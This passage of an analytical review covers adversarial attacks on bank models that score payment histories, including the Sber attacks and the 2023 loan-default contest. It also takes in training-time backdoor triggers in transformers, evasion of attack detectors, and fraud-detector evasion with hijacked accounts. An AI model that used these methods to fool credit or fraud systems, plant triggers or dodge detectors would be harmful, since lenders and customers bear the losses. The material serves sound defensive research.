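Sampling Fool, which uses no gradient, blanks out some records at random and has a language model fill the gaps with plausible codes. It does this 100 or 200 times (the paper gives both numbers) and keeps the version that most lowers the substitute's confidence in the correct answer. Concat Sampling Fool does the same with blank records at the end of the history, and a sequential version chooses those records one by one.

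The group had developed these ideas in two papers from 2020. In the first, Fursov and colleagues turned a whole history into a single embedding z₀, changed it, and used a second network to turn the result back into a list of payments. Their gradient-based attack, CASCADA, looked for

z′ = argmin [ C(z) + λ · D(z, z₀) ],

where C is a substitute model's score for the correct answer, D is a learned estimate of how many records would change, and λ sets the balance between them. They tested it on a model that guessed customers' gender from three days of payments, about ten records each. CASCADA lowered the model's accuracy by 32 percentage points and changed about a fifth of the history. A random search in the same space lowered accuracy by 55 points, but it rewrote 72% of the history, so little of the original customer remained. HotFlip, an existing attack that uses gradients to swap single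 codes, lowered accuracy by 26 points and changed only a tenth. The 2021 attacks also work on single records, which makes it much easier to limit the number of changes.

The second paper, *Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attacks on Categorical Sequence Classifiers* (2020), presents an attack that tunes a language model to produce sequences that fool a classifier. *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers* (2021), the group's version for text, describes Sampling Fool as a simple baseline that uses the language model without this tuning. Sampling Fool later proved to be the hardest attack to defend against.

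### How many predictions changed

The table shows the share of predictions that changed when the team added records to the end. Target and substitute are both GRUs.

| Task | Attack | Records added | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 1 | Concat FGSM | 4 | 53% | 100% |
| Age 1 | Concat Sampling Fool | 2 | 51% | 77% |
| Age 2 | Concat FGSM | 4 | 81% | 95% |
| Age 2 | Concat Sampling Fool | 2 | 75% | 85% |
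| Client leaving | Concat FGSM | 4 | 54% | 65% |
| Client leaving | Concat Sampling Fool | 2 | 38% | 47% |
| Default | Concat FGSM | 6 | 56% | 86% |
| Default | Concat Sampling Fool | 6 | 27% | 20% |

In the black-box test on default prediction, adding six records to the end of a history was more effective than replacing an average of 8.4 records anywhere in it, which changed only 33% of predictions. Restricting the attacker to new purchases therefore gave the bank no protection in this test, although it should make the attack harder. With full access to the model, replacement changed 98% of predictions.

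Concat Sampling Fool did worse on the default model with full access than without it. This is odd, because an attacker who can test candidates on the target itself should choose better ones. The paper doesn't comment on the result.

According to the paper's text, changing an average of two records or fewer fools a model with a probability of at least 0.8. The main black-box results don't support this. Attacks that added two records changed between 38% and 75% of predictions, except for the sequential form of Concat Sampling Fool on Age 2, which changed 88%. The 88% is doubtful because the paper also reports a score that divides each success by the number of records changed. With two added records, that score should be 0.44, but the paper gives 0.39, which corresponds to 78%. The claim fits a few results elsewhere in the paper, such as the white-box 85% on Age 2, but it does not hold in general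 and is far from true for loan default.

The measure is a bigger problem for anyone interested in lending. The paper describes it as the share of customers whom the model still classifies correctly, but the formula gives the share whose predictions stay the same, right or wrong. Replacement with full access changed 98% of the default predictions, but only about 86% had been correct before the attack. At least 12% of customers therefore went from a wrong prediction to a right one, and the paper counts these as successes for the attacker.

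The measure also combines changes from "will default" to "will repay" with changes in the opposite direction. If the 86% for added records consisted only of the first kind, the model would have had to class at least 86% of customers as defaulters before the attack. More likely, a large share of the changes turned good customers into predicted defaulters, which no applicant would want. The Lending Club experiments attacked only bad loans, so they measured the success rate a lender needs to know. For Sber's models, the success rate for real defaulters could be higher or lower than the published figures.

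Many predictions also changed because the models were already unsure. On Age 1, the black-box version of Concat FGSM changed 53% of predictions but lowered the model's confidence in its original answer by only 7 percentage points on average. On the default task, the average drop was 22 points. The paper reports no test of how many predictions would change if the purchase codes were chosen at random. It includes random purchases only in its comparison of how realistic the histories look.

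On the client-leaving data, adding more records changed more predictions, and long histories were harder to attack than short ones. A new customer may therefore need fewer purchases to change the model's prediction than someone who has banked there for years.

### A different substitute and small amounts

An outsider probably won't know what kind of network the bank uses, so the team also attacked an LSTM using a CNN, and a CNN using a GRU. The figures are again the share of predictions that Concat FGSM changed.

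| Task | GRU attacked with a GRU | LSTM attacked with a CNN | CNN attacked with a GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 1 | 53% | 70% | 98% |
| Age 2 | 81% | 20% | not reported |
| Client leaving | 54% | 57% | 47% |
| Default | 56% | 36% | 50% |

The paper concludes that attacks become markedly weaker when the substitute and target models have different architectures. This holds for Age 2 and, to a lesser degree, for default, where the share of the LSTM's predictions that changed fell to 36% with a CNN substitute. But the attacks became stronger on Age 1, so a bank can't count on an unusual architecture to protect it. The comparison changes the target as well as the substitute, so the attacks on Age 1 may be stronger because the LSTM and the CNN are easier to fool on that dataset.

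The team suggests that added records still worked on the LSTM because recurrent networks give more weight to the end of a history. If so, added records have the most influence at the end, which is also the most convenient place for a customer to add them.

Raising the limit on the amount spent helped the attack only slightly, and not consistently. With one added record on Age 1, Concat FGSM changed 91% of predictions with a limit of 300 (in an unspecified currency), 80% with a limit of 1,000, and 96% with a limit of 100,000. These rates are far above the black-box 53% for four records, so this was probably a white-box test. The team concludes that the model gets most of its information from the merchant code.

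This is bad news for a bank that hoped to make the attack expensive, but the team tested only one task, predicting age. What a person buys may predict their age better than how much they spend, whereas the sums going in and out of an account could well matter more for default. The experiment would need to be repeated on the default data before a lender could rely on the result.

### An outsider with a third of the bank's data

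In the team's black-box scenario, the attacker never sees the target model but has 35% of the dataset. For the default task, that means the payment histories of about 116,000 customers and a record of who defaulted. The team calls the scenario realistic because the model is hidden, but no loan applicant has comparable data.

This use of "black-box" is common in research. In *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a study of image classifiers, the attacker starts with some or all of the training data and can also query the target. *BUZz* (2019) gives the attacker the entire training set and calls the result the strongest black-box attacker. The Sber team's attacker is weaker in that it sends no queries to the target while building the attack. But under NIST's definition it is closer to grey-box, because it has the bank's data format and a large sample of its customers with their outcomes.

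A former employee with a copy of the database could have such data, and so could a criminal who bought a leaked one. Another bank would have histories and outcomes for its own customers, but the study doesn't test whether a substitute trained on one bank's customers works against another bank's model. It also doesn't test smaller samples. The threat would be far more serious if a substitute trained on 1% of the data worked almost as well as one trained on the 35% used in the study. The June 2020 paper used even more, training the substitute on half of the data.

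The practical danger from applicants acting alone is that someone with good data could work out which purchases help and sell the list to them. The buyers would need no data or software. This would work best if the same few codes helped almost everyone. Concat FGSM appears to have found such codes, since on Age 1 it used only 8% of the 187 available, or about 15.

### Retraining on attacked histories

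The simplest defence was adversarial training. On Age 2, about 15,000 adversarial examples were enough to make the GRU robust against most of the attacks, and the team reports similar results on the other datasets. Age 2 has fewer than 7,000 customers, so that is at least two altered histories per customer. A bank needs only computer time to produce them.

Sampling Fool still worked after retraining. A likely reason is that a model can learn to give less weight to the few codes FGSM keeps using, but not to the much wider range of ordinary purchases that Sampling Fool draws on.

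In the retraining experiments, each model was trained and tested on the same single attack. The paper doesn't report how well the retrained models performed on ordinary histories, where some of the Lending Club models failed badly. The team also didn't design a new attack against the retrained model. A later contest on loan-default data, described in *Designing an attack-defense game* (2023), gave that task to outside teams.

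### Detecting an attacked history

The other defence leaves the scoring model unchanged and trains a second GRU to recognise attacked histories. Half of the test histories were genuine and half were attacked, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Attack | Age 1 | Age 2 | Client leaving | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concat FGSM | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Concat Sampling Fool | 99.8% | 98.6% | 96.7% | 98.8% |
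| FGSM | 49.3% | 94.6% | 80.0% | 95.3% |
| Sampling Fool | 50.0% | 62.3% | 66.1% | 42.2% |

The detector catches the attacks that a customer could carry out. It mostly misses Sampling Fool, but only in the version that rewrites old records, which a customer can't do. The June 2020 paper reported similar results for the original Sampling Fool, with a detector ROC AUC of 0.69 on both payment datasets. When the same method has to add its purchases at the end of the history, the detector recognises about 97% to 100% of cases.

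Concat FGSM is easy to detect because the purchases it adds are unusual. On Age 1, only 11% of the codes it added already appeared in the customer's own history, and the altered histories had a perplexity of 17.8. Codes drawn at random gave 7.5, and codes drawn according to how common they are gave 3.0. Concat Sampling Fool's histories were more ordinary, with a perplexity of 6.0, but the detector caught nearly all of them, perhaps because it only had to check the last two records.

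Accuracy of 99% on evenly mixed data would still be of little use in a bank. Suppose one customer in 10,000 attacks the model and the detector misclassifies 1% of attackers and 1% of honest customers.

| Out of 1,000,000 customers | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 99 |
| Honest customers | 999,900 | 9,999 |

The bank would get 10,098 alerts, of which 99, or about one in 100, would be real. Many of the false alarms would come from people who had just moved house, gone on holiday or had a baby, since their latest purchases also differ from their earlier ones. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest customer in 10,000. Even the scores of 100% don't show that a detector is this accurate, because one that made no mistakes on 1,000 honest histories could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 false alarms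 in this example.

The bank could reduce the burden by running the detector only on customers who apply for a loan and would be approved, and by asking flagged applicants for more documents instead of refusing them. If one in 100 applicants were an attacker, half of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

The detector also faced attacks that took no account of it. Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, built one that does. At each step, it tries to raise

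L(f(x), y) − α · log D(x),

where L is the loss of the target model f, D(x) is a detector's estimate of the probability that x is an attacked sequence, and α sets how much weight the attack gives to staying hidden. On six public time-series datasets, this gave a better balance between fooling the model and escaping detection than the standard attacks did. None of the datasets contained payments, and the method changes continuous values, not merchant codes. But an attacker could add the same second term when choosing purchases, using a home-made detector in place of the bank's. The near-perfect detection rates for added records would then probably fall, though it is hard to say by how much, because a customer with only a few purchases to choose has little room to satisfy both aims.

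### From recurrent networks to transformers

Payment companies have since turned to transformers, which they first train on huge collections of transactions and then adapt to particular tasks. *CADENCE* (2026) lists such models at the Brazilian bank Nubank, at Visa and at the fraud-detection company Featurespace. Visa trained a newer model, TREASURE, on six billion card transactions to predict each cardholder's next one. Its developers wrote in *TREASURE* (2025) that they were working toward full production use. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with about 7 billion parameters at the payment company Ant International. In a four-month live experiment, it reduced the loss rate by 37.88% relative to a system called XGB-Online.

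Research on attacks has moved more slowly. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of trustworthy AI in finance, still uses the 2021 Sber study as its example of an attack on transaction records. The results for GRUs may not hold for transformers, which have no built-in tendency to favour the latest record. Two studies of other threats, though, suggest that a record added at the end can strongly affect a transformer.

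*Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on training. The attacker picks two rare merchant codes, adds one of them to the end of 10% of the training histories and gives those histories the wrong label. The trained model then tends to give the wrong answer when a history ends with that code. On a task that asks whether a customer is married, a poisoned transformer was wrong for 84% of histories with the code, while the clean model was wrong about 37% of the time.

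The version of this attack that is hardest to detect changes only the embeddings of the two rare codes, so the model's output is unchanged for any customer who has never used them. A bank that checked the model on ordinary histories would find nothing wrong. Someone at the bank or a supplier has to make the change, but afterwards any customer who knows the code can exploit it with a single purchase.

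Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026), in *πCreds*, tested real purchases on a language model. Their system lets a model read someone's private records inside secure hardware and issue a signed statement about them, without showing the records to anyone. They list creditworthiness as a possible use, but they attacked a score out of 10 for how much a person knows about electronics. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, based the score on 20 Amazon purchases.

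The attacker knew the whole model and could add any real Amazon products to the list within a budget. The search first spent the budget on copies of the cheapest suitable item, then swapped them one at a time for items that pushed the score further from the correct one. Because there was no true answer, Breckenridge and colleagues treated the scores of three leading language models as correct and measured the error as the distance to the nearest. The average error was 0.45 points without an attack, 1.24 with a budget of 20 dollars and 1.75 with 100 dollars. The system ignored purchases under 10 dollars, so the smaller budget bought at most two items.

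As in the Sber study, a couple of cheap purchases had a clear effect. However, the language model read product titles, which vary far more than a few hundred merchant codes. The error also counts changes in either direction, so some of these purchases may have made the buyer look less knowledgeable.

Breckenridge and colleagues suggest counting only purchases older than a certain age, so that an attacker would have to plan ahead. This would suit a bank that scores payment histories, since purchases made the day before a loan application would not affect the score. A three-month delay would deter many people, although an organised group could wait. The bank's scores would be less accurate, however, because the records it ignores may include the first signs that a customer has lost a job or stopped paying other debts.

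## A contest over a loan-default model

In the Sber study, one team designed both the attacks and the defences, whereas in the Data Fusion Contest 2023, rival teams attacked and defended a model that predicts loan default. *Designing an attack-defense game*, the organisers' account of the contest, concludes that the best defence is to hide the model from attackers. Hiding it helped a great deal against attackers who guessed its type wrongly, but much less against those who guessed well.

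### The data and the rules

The organisers trained a GRU on a year of payments by 50,000 bank customers. It processes a customer's last 300 transaction records, each with a merchant category code, an amount, a currency and a time, and estimates the probability of default. According to *Contest legeng*, the organisers' web page, a customer in default is at least 90 days behind on payments. The GRU's ROC AUC was about 0.7.

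About 4% of the customers had defaulted. This was higher than the bank's real default rate because the organisers chose customers from a larger set to make the numbers of defaulters and non-defaulters less unequal.

Attackers received the GRU with all its weights, along with data on 7,080 customers with known outcomes and 4,200 without. They could change the merchant code and the amount in up to ten of each customer's 300 records. Every new amount had to lie within the usual range for its merchant code, since banks often have other models that catch implausible payments. Attackers could not add or delete records, or change times or currencies.

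A real customer can only add payments, so the contest tested what an insider or a hacker could do with access to the bank's records. The organisers acknowledge this on their page, telling entrants that they have gained this access "even more mysteriously" than they gained the model.

### An open phase and a tournament

In the open phase, attackers worked against the organisers' GRU and scored points for the drop in its ROC AUC. Defenders submitted models of their own, which the organisers ran on ordinary histories and on histories they had attacked themselves. A defender's score was the harmonic mean of the two ROC AUCs,

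2 / (1/AUC_ordinary + 1/AUC_attacked),

which is low if either one is low. A model with 0.72 on ordinary data and 0.68 under attack would score 0.699.

The ten best teams in each track then entered two solutions apiece in a tournament. The organisers ran all 20 attacks against all 20 defences and ranked each solution by its average score. Attackers had 24 hours to alter a new set of histories and never saw the models they were attacking. The organisers held one tournament halfway through the contest and another at the end. Some teams had entered both tracks, so after the first tournament the organisers stopped counting a team's attacks on its own model.

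### Attacks with full access

The organisers' baseline attack was crude. It took the customer in each class whom the GRU classified with the highest confidence and copied that customer's last ten transactions into the histories of customers in the opposite class. After the attack, the GRU still had a ROC AUC of about 0.69.

The 58 entrants in the attack track made 649 submissions, and the best attacks lowered the GRU's score to about 0.25 or less. At 0.25, the model's ranking would be more accurate if the bank reversed it.

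Exactly reversing the GRU's ranking would have produced a ROC AUC of 0.3 (1 minus 0.7). The best teams got below that without knowing which customers had defaulted, so they must have predicted defaults better than the GRU did, presumably with models of their own. As in the Sber study, the AUC doesn't show how many defaulters would have got a loan, because the attacks also made good customers look risky.

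Most teams used some form of brute force. In the organisers' later experiments, the search works as follows for each customer.

1. Generate 1,000 versions of the history, each with one record changed.
2. Compute the model's score for each version and keep the one that moves the score furthest in the wrong direction.
3. Start again from that version, and stop after ten changes.

With 300 records and about 1,000 merchant codes, there are about 300,000 possible single changes, not counting different amounts. The attack therefore tries only a small sample of them at each step and takes 10,000 calculations per customer in total.

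The winning attack, a variation on Sampling Fool, was more thorough. It generated 10,000 candidates at each step and kept the best 100 instead of only one. It chose at random, with equal odds, whether to score candidates with the GRU or with 100 boosted-tree models, each trained on a different selection of features. Each of these models was much worse than the GRU at predicting default, but that did not matter for the attack, because a change that fools many different models is more likely to fool one the attacker has never seen.

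### Attacks on hidden models

The attacks did far less damage in the tournament. *Designing an attack-defense game* reports an average ROC AUC loss of about 0.05 for the stronger attacks and almost zero for others. On the final leaderboard, the winner's average was 0.057, the tenth team's was 0.017, and the mean for all ten teams was 0.033.

The difference between a loss of more than 0.4 in the open phase and about 0.05 in the tournament overstates the value of secrecy. In the tournament, the attackers could no longer see the model, but they also faced the ten best defending teams instead of an unprotected GRU.

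The best defence scored 0.6995 and the tenth 0.6145. The team Laboratory won the defence track but came last of the ten finalists in attack.

Small differences on these leaderboards mean little. Each tournament used about 3,500 customers, and at a 4% default rate, about 140 of them would have defaulted. With so few defaulters, the standard error of a ROC AUC near 0.7 is about 0.025. Comparisons between models on the same customers are more precise, but a lead of 0.01 could easily be luck.

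### How the defences worked

The simplest defence kept the GRU but changed its input. It drew a random 90% of a customer's records, shuffled them and computed the score, then repeated this ten times and averaged the results. Shuffling probably matters more than dropping records, because an attack on a GRU can exploit a record's position as well as its content. Dropping records can't be the main protection, since on average nine of the attacker's ten changes survive each draw. Shuffling also raised the ROC AUC on ordinary histories from 0.704 to 0.713, which suggests that the order of payments helps little in predicting default in these data.

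The other defences used gradient-boosted trees, which take about 400 totals and averages as input instead of individual records. Most of these cover a single merchant code, such as the average amount spent in pharmacies. The teams had only about 280 labelled defaulters, so they trained the trees to imitate the shuffled GRU's scores, a method called *distillation*. This gave the trees some of what the GRU had learned from 50,000 customers, and they outperformed it on ordinary data.

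The winning team added two protections. First, it combined two ordinary boosted models with three that used only features an attacker could not change under the contest's rules. Second, it added a *filter*, another boosted model that estimated whether an attacker had altered a transaction, judging each one separately. The scoring model then ignored the suspicious transactions.

False alarms are much less of a problem for this kind of filter than for the detectors in the Sber study. If the filter wrongly rejects a genuine purchase, the score is based on slightly less information, but nobody has to investigate a customer. On ordinary histories, the filtered ensemble had a ROC AUC of 0.753, about the same as the 0.752 of the five-model ensemble without a filter.

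A model that uses only the unchangeable features is immune to every attack the rules allowed, but it predicts default less well. Its ROC AUC was 0.631 on the private half of the data and 0.688 on the public half, compared with 0.728 and 0.742 for ordinary boosted trees. The immunity also depends on the rules, because without merchant codes and amounts the model has to rely on times and currencies, and a real customer can choose when to pay and in which currency.

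### Attacks against defences

After the contest, the organisers rebuilt the main attacks and defences and tested them against each other. The table gives the ROC AUC of each defended model on the public data. The column headings show which model the attacker used to choose the changes. The last column is the mean over all seven attacks, including three not shown.

| Defended model | No attack | GRU, by search | GRU, by gradient | Boosted trees, by search | Winner's boosted ensemble, by search | Mean under attack |
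|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRU | 0.704 | 0.396 | 0.334 | 0.692 | 0.688 | 0.555 |
| Shuffled GRU | 0.713 | 0.705 | 0.713 | 0.711 | 0.713 | 0.708 |
| Boosted trees | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.741 | 0.378 | 0.604 | 0.598 |
| Two boosted models | 0.743 | 0.741 | 0.746 | 0.425 | 0.701 | 0.643 |
| Five boosted models | 0.752 | 0.747 | 0.754 | 0.535 | 0.725 | 0.683 |
| Boosted ensemble with filter | 0.753 | 0.756 | 0.752 | 0.716 | 0.751 | 0.741 |

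With full access, the gradient-based attack, a version of the Sber team's FGSM, damaged the GRU more than the search did. But its changes had almost no effect on boosted trees. Ten random changes did more harm to the trees, lowering their score to 0.727.

The organisers conclude that boosted trees resist attacks better than neural networks, but the table supports this only for attacks built on a different model. When the attacker searched on the boosted trees themselves, the trees' ROC AUC fell to 0.378, slightly below the GRU's 0.396 under the same kind of attack.

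Adding models that the attacker can't influence helped less than one might expect. In the ensemble of five, the three protected models had three quarters of the weight, yet an attack on ordinary boosted trees lowered the ensemble's ROC AUC from 0.752 to 0.535. The two exposed models may produce more widely spread scores, which would give them more influence than their weights suggest.

The filtered ensemble had a mean of 0.741, compared with 0.555 for the plain GRU, but the attacks did not test the two equally. Four of the seven used the plain GRU to choose their changes, and none used the filtered ensemble. The attacks on boosted trees and on the winner's ensemble did not use the GRU at all, and under these two the plain GRU lost 0.013 on average, while the filtered ensemble lost 0.020.

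Comparing boosted ensembles shows the filter's effect more clearly. Under the attack on boosted trees, the filtered ensemble kept a ROC AUC of 0.716, while the five models without a filter fell to 0.535. The organisers found a similar effect in data on customers leaving a bank, where histories average about 100 records. After five changes, ordinary boosted trees fell from 0.823 to 0.338, while the filtered ensemble fell only from 0.799 to 0.776.

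### Nobody attacked the filter

None of the listed attacks was built to get past the filter. An attacker with a copy of the filter could add one rule to the search, discarding any candidate record the filter would reject. An attacker without a copy could train their own, as Sokerin and colleagues did with the detector in their concealed attack. The organisers also tried substitutions with rarer merchant codes and more realistic amounts, which might look less suspicious, but that search didn't use the filter's output either.

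The filter had a further advantage because its makers trained it on examples of several attacks, possibly including some of those in the table. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) found that many defences for image models only exploited weaknesses in particular attacks and gave no real robustness. The contest doesn't show whether the same is true of the filter.

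An attacker might even use the filter to delete records, which the contest's rules forbade. Changing a damaging payment into an obviously false one could cause the filter to remove it. Removing ten records out of 300 may not matter much, since the shuffled GRU leaves out 30 at random without losing accuracy, but removing ten carefully chosen ones could matter more.

The shuffled GRU also needs a harder test, because none of the searches in the table used it to choose the changes. The organisers' gradient-based attack on it lowered its ROC AUC only to 0.698, but a search that averaged each candidate's score over many shuffles might lower it further.

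### Is secrecy the best defence?

The organisers base their conclusion on how poorly attacks transfer between models. The results for ordinary boosted trees, which start at 0.742, show how much an attack's success depends on the attacker's guess.

| Model the attacker searched on | ROC AUC of the boosted trees |
|---|---|
| None (ten random changes) | 0.727 |
| The GRU | 0.719 |
| The winner's boosted ensemble | 0.604 |
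| The boosted trees themselves | 0.378 |

An attacker who wrongly assumed that the bank used a GRU would do little more damage than random changes would. An attacker using a separate boosted ensemble would cause a loss of 0.138, over a third of the loss with full access. Guessing the type of model may not be difficult, since the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops mostly used tree-based models.

An attacker can target more than one kind of model at once. A search that used the average score of the GRU and the winner's ensemble found one set of changes that lowered the plain GRU to 0.440 and the boosted trees to 0.667.

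The tournament made attacks easier than they would be outside it, because every team had labelled histories from the same bank and the original GRU, from which other teams had distilled their defences. It also made them harder, because attackers could not query the hidden models. *Boundary on the Table* reports success rates above 90% for an attack that sees only a model's decisions and uses few queries for each record. However, the attack ranks features by their SHAP values, and computing those normally takes many more queries. A bank that limits repeated applications could make such an attack much harder.

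Computer security specialists tend to distrust secrecy as a defence. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) cites Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that designers should assume the adversary knows the system. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of ten years of research on attacks, notes that when a defence hides a model's gradient, attackers can easily get round it by training a substitute model.

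A large study of image models offers better support for secrecy. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) tested nine transfer attacks on 181 models. Attacks worked best when the substitute and the target had both been trained to resist attacks, or when neither had. A defender could therefore benefit from hiding even whether the model had such training.

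Matching the substitute to the target helped much more when the target was undefended. On a dataset of small images, attacks on undefended models reduced accuracy by about 49 percentage points more when the substitute was also undefended. For defended models, using a defended substitute added only about 5 points. If the same holds for payment data, banks with undefended models benefit most from secrecy.

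Fenaux and colleagues also found that testing only with undefended substitutes could understate the damage by a factor of up to 3.73. The organisers' experiments have a similar gap, since no attacker used a substitute with a filter. The filter was also secret in the tests where it did well, so those results can't show that secrecy is the better defence. A bank can use both, but only the filter might still help after the model leaks.

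### Two weeks to break a model

The organisers estimate from the top scores over time that attackers who have a model need about two weeks to break it completely. They advise banks to act quickly after a leak. The Luxembourg bank in the overdraft study would need more than two weeks to deploy a retrained model.

The estimate depends on how many teams took part, how hard they worked and what they knew at the start. Much of the time presumably went into finding a method. That method is now public, so someone who obtained a similar model today might need much less time.

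The 42 entrants in the defence track also made most of their progress in about two weeks, and the top score did not improve in the last month. The organisers first took this to mean that the teams needed more information and better data. They later suggested that the models were already fully protected against the baseline attack. If so, the defenders stopped improving because the open phase no longer challenged them.

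### Triggers planted during training

A bank that keeps its model secret still has to trust the people who built it. Someone involved in training can plant a *trigger*, a pattern that makes the model give a chosen answer whenever it appears. *CatBack* (2025), a study of such attacks on tables of data, defines success as

F(T(x)) = yₜ for every record x,

where F is the model, T adds the trigger to a record and yₜ is the answer the attacker wants. The attacker can plant the trigger in the training data, in the code that loads the data, or directly in the model's learned weights.

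The best-hidden attack by Ermilova and colleagues changes only the embeddings of two rare merchant codes. It worked well on all four types of model that predicted marital status, making them give the wrong answer for 82% to 86% of histories with a trigger. Results were mixed for two other tasks, predicting customers' age group and whether they would leave the bank. The attacked models were wrong for 41% to 76% of histories with a trigger, but clean models were already wrong for 36% to 45% of ordinary histories. The marital-status dataset is by far the largest of the three, which may explain the difference.

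The most reliable version used a transformer with three outputs. The first gave normal predictions, the second gave false ones, and the third chose between them by detecting the trigger, here a pair of merchant codes. This detector was correct about 99% of the time, and the second output gave the wrong answer for 95% to nearly 100% of histories with the trigger.

On ordinary histories from customers who might leave the bank, the three-output model agreed with a separate clean model 81% of the time, versus 62% for a simpler poisoned transformer. But on the age data, it agreed slightly less often than the simpler model. Anyone who inspected the model would see the extra outputs, so this method would suit a supplier that sells predictions without revealing the model.

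The contest's simplest defence, shuffling the records, might disable some triggers. In an LSTM with attention, the trigger worked only at the very end of the history, and shuffling would usually move it elsewhere. The trigger's position made almost no difference in a convolutional network.

Tree models are vulnerable to planted triggers too. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cites strong attack results against XGBoost, including some from a method that leaves every training label correct, so checking the labels would not expose it. The paper's own attack targets pretrained models such as TabPFN. It needs no access to their training and plants triggers among the past examples that such a model uses for comparison.

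## Card-fraud detectors and attackers with stolen cards

The contest's attackers could rewrite ten records in a customer's history and, in the open phase, test their changes on a copy of the model. A thief with a stolen card can only make new payments, and may lose the card each time one fails. In a simulation with most of these limits, a program that learned from its failures still got 97% of its payments past a neural network. It got only 28% past a random forest, which is closer to the models most banks use.

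### What a card thief can see and change

A loan applicant who attacks a scoring model starts with a real application and tries to change it as little as possible. A thief with a stolen card has no original payment to modify and can use any payment that goes through and is worth making, so a limit ε on the distance from an original record does not apply.

*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways in which thieves are worse off than the attackers in most research. Fraud detectors judge a payment partly by *aggregated features*, which the bank computes from earlier payments, such as the card's average payment over the past 30 days. A payment of 300 euros is unusual if the owner normally spends 30 euros but ordinary if they normally spend 250, and a thief who has never seen the card's history doesn't know which is true.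 Neither thieves nor honest customers know the features that describe the shop, such as the number of recent frauds at its payment terminal.

Even a thief who knew the card's history couldn't set the aggregated features freely. An attack that edits features directly might produce a 60-euro payment and a daily total of 50 euros, which is impossible because the total includes the payment.

The thief also can't take a payment back, and has to decide on the spot whether to pay now or wait. If the payment fails, the bank may block the card. If it succeeds, the thief still can't be sure that the detector classified it as legitimate, because an investigator may look at the payment later and block the card. Meanwhile, the bank may retrain the detector, and what the thief has learned about the old one may no longer apply.

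These limits matter less the more cards a thief has. A thief with an endless supply could use each card once, ignore later blocks, and learn fast enough to finish before the detector changed. The 2023 paper raises the question of how many cards an attacker would need to be a realistic threat, but doesn't answer it.

Thieves do have one advantage, which is that a payment can look strange to a person as long as it fools the detector. Most research on adversarial examples assumes that a person might look at the altered input, so the change has to be hard to notice. But Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) point out in *FRAUD-RLA* that investigators see only the few payments that the detector ranks as most suspicious. Employees using the overdraft system in Luxembourg likewise reviewed only the requests that the model would refuse. The argument leaves out the cardholder, who may notice the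 payment on a statement and report it. By then the money is gone, but the thief loses the card and the bank gains a confirmed fraud to learn from.

### Transfers from hijacked accounts

Some of the first experiments let the attacker read the otherwise unseen history. Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018), in *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system*, built a tool that disguised frauds as a customer's normal behaviour and tested it on data from one of the largest Italian banks. Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, then gave the attacker a substitute model.

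The 2020 study covers online bank transfers, not card payments. The attacker takes over a customer's account with malware or a phishing message, so they can see a month of past transactions (18 on average). They can freely choose only the amount and time of each transfer.

The substitute is a random forest trained on transfers from 2012 and 2013, while the bank's detectors were trained on transfers from 2014 and 2015. The substitute scores each planned transfer together with the victim's history, and the attacker drops any transfer it flags. The attacker needs no gradient and sends no test queries to the bank.

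The real data contained no frauds, so the researchers added simulated ones, designed with help from banking experts. Each detector flagged the highest-scoring 1% of transactions, about as many as a bank's staff can check. The table shows the results for an attacker who knew nothing about the detector. "Passed" is the share of attempted transfers that the detector missed, and "noticed" is the share of victims for whom it caught the attack.

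| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | 20 planned transfers of 2,500 euros | 5 planned transfers of 15,000 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.8% | 63% passed, 93% noticed | 62% passed, 68% noticed |
| XGBoost | 6.4% | 80% passed, 69% noticed | 87% passed, 26% noticed |
| Hybrid | 10.3% | 54% passed, 100% noticed | 84% passed, 36% noticed |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 85% passed, 44% noticed | 88% passed, 22% noticed |
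| Logistic regression | 53.8% | 100% passed, 0% noticed | 98% passed, 5% noticed |
| BankSealer | 88.5% | 95% passed, 6% noticed | 75% passed, 26% noticed |

The bank used BankSealer. The hybrid detector combines a random forest with an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses a record and then rebuilds it. A poor copy suggests that the record is unusual.

BankSealer and logistic regression missed most ordinary frauds, so their high pass rates are weak evidence of the attack's effect. Carminati and colleagues had left BankSealer with the settings chosen by the bank's analysts, who mainly distrusted transfers from abroad. The attack made far more difference to the random forest, which missed about 4% of ordinary frauds but more than 60% of the filtered ones. This comparison is rough because the ordinary frauds followed different patterns of amount and timing.

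Attackers who planned 20 transfers per victim sent only about 12 on average, because the substitute flagged the rest. The random forest missed 63% of the transfers sent, but it flagged at least one in 93% of these attacks, which the pass rate doesn't show. If the bank freezes the account at the first alert, the attacker loses the remaining transfers. Fewer transfers gave the detectors fewer chances to notice an attack, and plans for five large transfers went unnoticed more often than plans for 20 small ones against every detector except logistic regression and BankSealer.

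The study concludes that extra knowledge helps the attacker little unless it is complete. Giving the attacker the bank's own training data or its list of features made no consistent difference. With full knowledge, every attempted transfer passed, but this was almost guaranteed because the attacker's filter was then a copy of the detector, and the attacker sent only transfers that the copy had accepted.

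The abstract reports that 60% to 100% of transfers passed, but some results are as low as 45%. The old data worked for training a substitute, but both datasets came from the same banking group, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could train a useful one on another bank's customers.

### Choosing whose account to use

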